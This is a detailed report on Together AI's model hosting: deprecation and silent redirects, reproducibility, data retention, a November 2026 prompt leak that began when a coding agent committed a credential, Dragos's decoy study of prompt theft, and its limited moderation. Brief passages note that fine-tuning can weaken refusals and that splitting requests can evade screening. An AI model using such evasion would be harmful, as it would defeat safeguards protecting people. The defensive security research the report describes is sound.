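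Together AI's policy distinguishes between upgrades and new models. An upgrade belongs to the same family, behaves much like its predecessor and costs at most 10 per cent more. After three days' notice, the company redirects requests for the old model to the upgrade, so customers' programs keep working unchanged. A release that differs more in behaviour, design or price counts as a new model. The old model then stays available alongside it for two weeks, and customers have to change the model name themselves.

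Together AI generally promises two or three weeks' notice by email before it removes a model, depending on how much the model is used and whether a newer version exists. It can remove models labelled as previews with less than a day's notice once they have been up for 30 days. Together AI's *Serverless deprecation and migration FAQ* (2026) says that support staff usually cannot restore a removed model for one account.

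The two chat models that Together AI removed on 22 October had been available for very different lengths of time. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, and Together AI was offering it by March 2025, so it lasted between 19 and 23 months. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 was added on 3 August 2026 and lasted 80 days. Its recommended replacement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, had been on serverless for only four days, although a slightly earlier V4.1 Flash had been available since September. The changelog lists the removals only on the day they took effect, so anyone relying on it would have had no warning, though customers may have heard earlier by email.

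DeepSeek's 80 days were closer to the norm. The changelog lists 18 chat models that Together added to its serverless service between January and June 2026. By 6 November, 15 had left or reached their scheduled removal date. The median stay, including the three that remained, was 119 days, or about four months. MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code lasted 75 days each. A team that spends a month testing a model can therefore expect about three months of use before it has to test another.

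Many removed models remain available on dedicated endpoints, including Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and Mixtral 8x7B, though this costs much more for light use. Dedicated models can also be removed, with the same two or three weeks' notice. In July 2026 the changelog listed a small version of Llama 3 8B as available on demand, but the current deprecations table lists it as unavailable on demand. DeepSeek-R1 is also unavailable on demand, so customers who want it must request a monthly reservation or deploy a copy in a custom container.

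### Repeating an old result

Suppose a researcher tested "DeepSeek-V3" through the API in November 2025 and wants to run the test again. On 17 December, Together AI began redirecting that name to V3-0324, an updated version from March 2025. On 23 January 2026, it began redirecting V3-0324 to V3.1, which added a separate thinking mode. The same script could have reached three different models in less than six weeks. Together AI removed V3.1 from its serverless service in May.

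Together AI may have switched DeepSeek-R1 to a newer version before it listed the change. In a July 2025 changelog entry, the company announced faster service for R1-0528, the May 2025 version, but gave the model's API name as plain DeepSeek-R1. It did not list a redirect between the two until December. If the July entry is correct, results reported for "DeepSeek-R1 via Together AI" from the second half of 2025 may have come from the newer version without the researchers knowing it.

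Some redirects involve larger changes. In January 2026, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B, which has twice as many parameters, and classed the change as an upgrade in the same lineage. It removed the 14B model from serverless 27 days later. The deprecations page still lists five redirects as active, but none of their target models was in the October catalogue.

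These changes affect production software less than research. A shop's customer-service bot may work just as well on the upgraded model, and a redirect prevents an outage. For a scientific comparison, an error is safer than a silent substitution because the researcher at least learns that the model has changed.

A dedicated endpoint may not run the same copy of a model as serverless did. Serverless customers called the FP8 Turbo version of Llama 3.3 70B. Together AI now directs them to the model's base name and notes that a dedicated deployment may use the underlying model instead of the serving variant. Some answers may change if the precision differs. Researchers who need an exact match should record the date, model name and precision, and keep their own copy of the weights.

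Embedding models turn text into lists of numbers so that a search program can find passages with similar meanings. Withdrawing one causes a different problem, because its numbers cannot be compared with those from another model. On 15 September 2026 Together AI removed multilingual-e5-large-instruct from its serverless catalogue without naming a replacement, and it does not offer the model on demand. A customer who had indexed documents with it would have to run the model elsewhere or reprocess all the documents with another one. By October, the serverless catalogue had no embedding models.

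Fine-tuning results can be just as hard to repeat. On 29 July 2026, Together AI removed more than 100 entries from its list of models for managed fine-tuning, including most of its Llama, Gemma and Qwen3 versions. In August it changed how it trains 13 of the remaining models and warned that new jobs would not reproduce earlier loss curves, even with the same data and settings. The company said the change improved quality, but customers had to retrain their models to get any improvement.

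Researchers can still run an open model after a host retires it, whereas nobody outside the company can run a retired closed model. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V3.1 and rent hardware for it. Together AI ran the model on four B200s in its own speed test, and four of them now cost about $36 an hour. A funded lab checking one result can afford that, but a student who had been paying a few dollars for tokens can't.

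### How much use runs through Together AI?

Together AI says it processes more than 400 trillion tokens a month, or about 13 trillion a day, across every model it serves. Tencent said, according to TechNode, that Hy4 flash, a smaller relative of Hy4, processed more than 50 trillion tokens on its first day. The two companies may count tokens differently, and first-day use of a new model on its maker's own services is probably unusual. Even so, Together AI's traffic is large for an independent host but modest compared with what a Chinese internet company can send to one of its own models.

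Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people benefit. A coding agent that rereads a long project at every step can use more tokens in an afternoon than a chatbot user does in a year. Traffic data from routers such as OpenRouter, which pass each request to one of several hosts, would help compare hosts on the same models, but it would exclude customers who call Together AI directly, as those with large contracts are likely to do.

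Together AI has supported research since its first year. The first version of HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite, ran open models on computing that Together supplied in 2022, which spared the researchers from setting up each large model themselves. Percy Liang, who leads HELM, is also a founder of Together, so this early and prominent example of the platform's research use is weaker evidence of demand than adoption by an unconnected group would be.

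Together AI can take only limited credit for any one release because rivals host the same models. Meta's launch list for Muse Spark Open also included Fireworks AI and Baseten, two American companies with similar services, along with Groq, Modal, Nebius and OpenRouter. A developer could have called the model through any of them that day. Developers could also download the weights from Hugging Face, and Meta advertised that two high-end Mac Studios could run them.

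Customers still benefit from having several hosts. They can switch when one is overloaded, raises its price or drops a model, and the shared API format makes switching fairly easy. Together AI also offers services beyond inference. It made post-training available for Muse Spark Open two days after the model's release, which is useful to teams that want to adapt a model too large for their own machines. For ordinary requests to a popular new model, Together AI is one of several good options.

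## Who sees the prompts, and what limits misuse?

Prompts are encrypted on the way to Together AI, but its servers have to decrypt them before a model can process them. If Together AI runs the model itself, the text goes through the software that checks the API key and counts tokens, then to the GPUs. Intermediate results may stay in the prompt cache afterwards. Together AI could read the text at any of these steps, and so could an intruder on the same machines.

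When a customer uses a passthrough model, Together AI forwards the prompt to the company that runs the model, and that company handles it under its own data policy. Closed models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image have to work this way because their developers do not release the weights. Prompts sent through Together Link also leave Together AI whenever they are routed to Claude Opus.

### Storage and zero data retention

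A privacy setting determines whether Together AI stores prompts and responses after a request. If storage is on, customers can delete the stored text in their settings. The December 2025 privacy policy lets Together AI use the data it collects to improve its services, but requires the customer's explicit consent for training models on that data.

With zero data retention (ZDR), the company promises not to store prompts or responses, or use them for any secondary purpose, "except as needed to provide the Services". That exception presumably covers the prompt cache. ZDR does not apply to text the company stored before the customer enabled it.

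The policy describes zero data retention (ZDR) as opt-in, while the newer documentation lists it as the default for new organisations. Customers with older accounts may need to check whether it is on. Some products also rely on files that customers upload. Since late September, Together AI has kept batch files for seven days, and customers have to delete fine-tuning data themselves.

Under ZDR, requests to passthrough models return an error, because Together AI cannot promise what another company will do with a prompt. To use these models, an administrator has to turn on prompt storage and then passthrough access, which switches off ZDR for the whole organisation. If a company does this so that its designers can use one closed image model, Together AI will also start storing the legal department's chat prompts. Setting up a separate organisation for the image work would presumably avoid this.

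### Running a Chinese model in the United States

Most of the chat models in the catalogue are Chinese, and many customers worry about where their data goes. When Together AI runs a DeepSeek model on its own machines, DeepSeek does not receive the prompt, because the model's weights are files of numbers and cannot send data back. A customer who calls DeepSeek's own API, however, sends the prompt to a company subject to Chinese law.

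Together AI's standard service does not guarantee that processing stays in the United States, and its privacy policy allows transfers to other countries. Since 16 October 2026, customers have been able to keep serverless processing in the United States by sending requests to a different address and paying 25 per cent more. The GLM-5.3 coding-agent turn that cost 4.6 cents with a warm cache would then cost 5.8 cents. All seven models in the launch announcement were Chinese: three from DeepSeek, two from Z.ai and one each from Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The option only controls where processing happens, so customers who also want to control storage need ZDR.

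American courts and agencies can demand data stored in the United States. Together AI says in its policy that it will tell customers when law enforcement requests their personal data, unless the law forbids it. If zero data retention (ZDR) is on, the company should have little stored text to hand over.

Moving the weights does not change what the model learned. A model trained to repeat the Chinese government's position on Taiwan will still repeat it when hosted in Virginia. In 2025, Perplexity, an AI search company, had to train DeepSeek-R1 further to get a version without such answers. A hidden flaw would also remain after the move if the model's maker had trained one in.

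US hosting also gives limited protection when the model controls a coding agent. The weights cannot open a network connection, but the agent's software can, and it runs commands that the model writes. A company worried about this risk should restrict which files and websites the agent can reach, regardless of who made the model.

### The leak of June and July prompts

On 21 November 2026, Together AI disclosed that an outsider had downloaded some of its customers' prompts. According to the company's *Security event* (2026), they were among those sent to its serverless service in June and July. Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) gives the company's account in more detail.

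Together AI stored samples of requests to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The requests were mostly from 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July. The company says it was authorised to collect them for software testing. An AI coding agent working on xorl, one of the company's public code projects, committed a credential for the private repository to the public code, where anyone could find it. Together AI's automated scanner detected the credential and the company reversed the change, but an outsider had already used the credential to download the samples.

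The outsider then searched the samples for credentials to other services and tested whether they worked. Five of these credentials were decoys that Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, had planted for a study. The study began in July, so the decoys probably came from that month's samples. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* gives the same order of events but also relies on Together AI's disclosure.

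Together AI says it has no reason to believe the outsider shared the samples, and it understands they have since been deleted. Customers cannot verify this. Anyone who sent a working password or key to one of the three models on those dates should replace it. The company hired an outside forensic firm, is working with law enforcement and says it has found no other leaks. When it published the notice, it was still reviewing whether the samples contained sensitive personal information and whether the outsider had found any real credentials. It promised to contact affected customers directly.

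The company also listed four changes:

- It is moving to credentials that open less or expire sooner, and to access without stored keys where possible.
- It checks all pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, for credentials.
- It has made ZDR the default for new accounts.
- It has updated its rules for using AI coding agents in development.

The first change addresses the cause most directly, because a credential that expires within an hour is of little use to someone who finds it the next day. The pull-request check may come too late on a public project, where outsiders can often see a proposed change before anyone accepts it. The ZDR default leaves less text to steal, but customers with older accounts have to turn ZDR on themselves.

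### Two million prompts with bait

Dragos published its study two days before Together AI's disclosure. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how Dragos planted decoys in about two million prompts and sent them to AI services between July and November. Each prompt contained a unique web link and fake keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The keys belonged to an empty account, so nobody had an honest reason to use them. According to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the researchers could identify which prompt someone had read from a login attempt with one of these keys.

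The method detects a person or program reading the prompts only if that reader uses the planted keys. A thief could copy the prompts without using the keys, so a host that triggered no alarms may still have had a breach.

The study found breaches at three hosts, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest, in which an attacker stole every request that Dragos sent to one host during a few short periods in late October. The stolen requests included some that the host had rejected before they reached a model, so the attacker was probably copying traffic as it arrived. The attacker sometimes tried the stolen keys within hours. Some of the requests stolen at the other two hosts had carried ZDR flags.

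Dragos has not named the three. The Together AI intruder tested five of its decoys, but that does not show that Together AI was among the three.

Sellers on one marketplace for AI inference collected prompts without having to break in. They offered models at the lowest prices and logged the prompts that came through. Some appeared to be individuals working from home. The operator of one router that Dragos tested had been sending part of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers.

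Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab's systems had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for ZDR or no data collection. Two articles covering a Reuters report, The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) and Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026), identify the lab as MiniMax. MiniMax said that its security system had opened the links to scan for threats, and that the company had stopped the practice and deleted the addresses.

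That explanation may account for the automatic visits Dragos saw, but not for the visits by people. Twenty-four days after the researchers sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. MiniMax did not comment on the Feishu post.

The MiniMax case shows that using an American host doesn't always keep data away from a Chinese lab. Prompts that Dragos sent to US companies reselling MiniMax's models triggered the same link-opening system, so those companies were passing the text back to the lab. Novita, another host, confirmed that it had forwarded some MiniMax requests to MiniMax's own API. None of these reports says that Together AI did so. Its documentation labels the models for which it forwards requests, but customers have to trust that the labels are accurate.

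OpenRouter responded on 22 November. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says it removed three providers, withdrew ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, and notified every customer who might have been affected. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's test to run continuously and is tracing network paths to find hosts that forward requests. It linked to Together AI's notice and to those from Novita and another provider, Phala. According to anoni.net, as of 1 December OpenRouter had not named the providers it removed.

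Together AI's rivals have also had breaches. Fireworks AI's second breach, disclosed in November, exposed some chats from Notion's AI assistant (Ofonagoro, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, 2026).

ZDR would probably have protected a customer from the Together AI leak, because the outsider took stored samples. It could not have stopped the late-October attacker, who copied prompts as they arrived. It is safest to keep passwords and keys out of prompts. That takes some care with coding agents, which may read a credentials file and send its contents to the model without the developer noticing.

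### Rules and filters

Together AI's terms of service prohibit unlawful use, and a model's licence may add limits. Meta's Llama licences ban uses such as developing weapons or malware, but the MIT licence on DeepSeek-R1 does not restrict use. The host's terms may therefore be the only contract that restricts what a customer does with a permissively licensed model.

Most chat models also refuse some requests because their makers trained them to. Those refusals come with the weights, whoever runs the model, but further training can weaken them, sometimes with only a small set of examples. Together AI sells such training as a service. When a customer uses a custom loss function, checking the training data alone would not reveal everything the model was being taught.

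Together AI has left extra filtering of chat to the customer. In earlier versions of its API, a developer could name a safety model in a request, and the service would use it to screen the conversation. The usual option was Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text by type of harm. For images, a safety checker ran by default in 2025, though most image models let the developer switch it off.

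Together AI removed Llama Guard 4 from its serverless service in August 2026. The October catalogue listed no moderation model, and the changelog shows none added by 5 November. Developers can still build a filter, for example by giving a general chat model a written policy and asking whether each message breaks it. At October prices, a check on gpt-oss-120b with 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens costs about $0.0002, or $210 for a million messages. A dedicated H100 running a moderation model around the clock is cheaper only above roughly 19 million checks a month. The general model may be slower and less consistent than one built for moderation, and the developer has to write and test the policy.

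Many developers will skip that work. A company building a homework helper for children has good reason to do it, but someone using the API to commit fraud does not. If filtering is left to customers, it will mostly protect the users of responsible products.

### Can a host stop misuse?

A host is well placed to catch and stop some misuse because it has the customer's account and payment details, handles every prompt and answer, and can cut off access at once. For the largest models, it also controls hardware that few individuals could afford. Someone banned from using Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B would have to rent more than a dozen H100s to run it themselves.

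However, anyone can download the weights and run them elsewhere, or open an account with another host. Smaller models need only one GPU, and even Muse Spark Open does not require a data centre. A well-funded group could rent a GPU cluster, possibly from Together AI, and run its own software on it, which would leave the host with no API traffic to inspect.

Each argument is right about a different group of users. A ban would probably stop a casual user who lacks technical skill and wants one of the largest models. It would do little to stop an organised group, or anyone for whom a small model is enough. A host's controls are also more useful if its rivals enforce similar rules, because a banned customer then has fewer places to go.

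Even the people a host could stop are hard to find. In the talk *Guardrails Gone Wild*, Together AI's head of security said the company processed millions of prompts a day from more than 450,000 developers and businesses (Chamorro, 2025). Suppose there are five million prompts a day and one in a million is a request for help with a serious crime. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless prompt in a thousand would raise about 5,000 false alarms a day and catch at most five real cases. Staff could not investigate them all, so the host would have to miss more real cases or let software block requests without review.

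Zero data retention (ZDR) makes misuse harder to detect. A host can screen each prompt as it arrives without storing it, but a careful user can split a dangerous project into requests that each look harmless. Spotting the pattern requires some record of earlier requests, and an outsider can take stored prompts, as happened at Together AI. The host could keep only the screening results, which would reveal much less if they leaked, but then no one could go back and read what a suspicious customer had asked.
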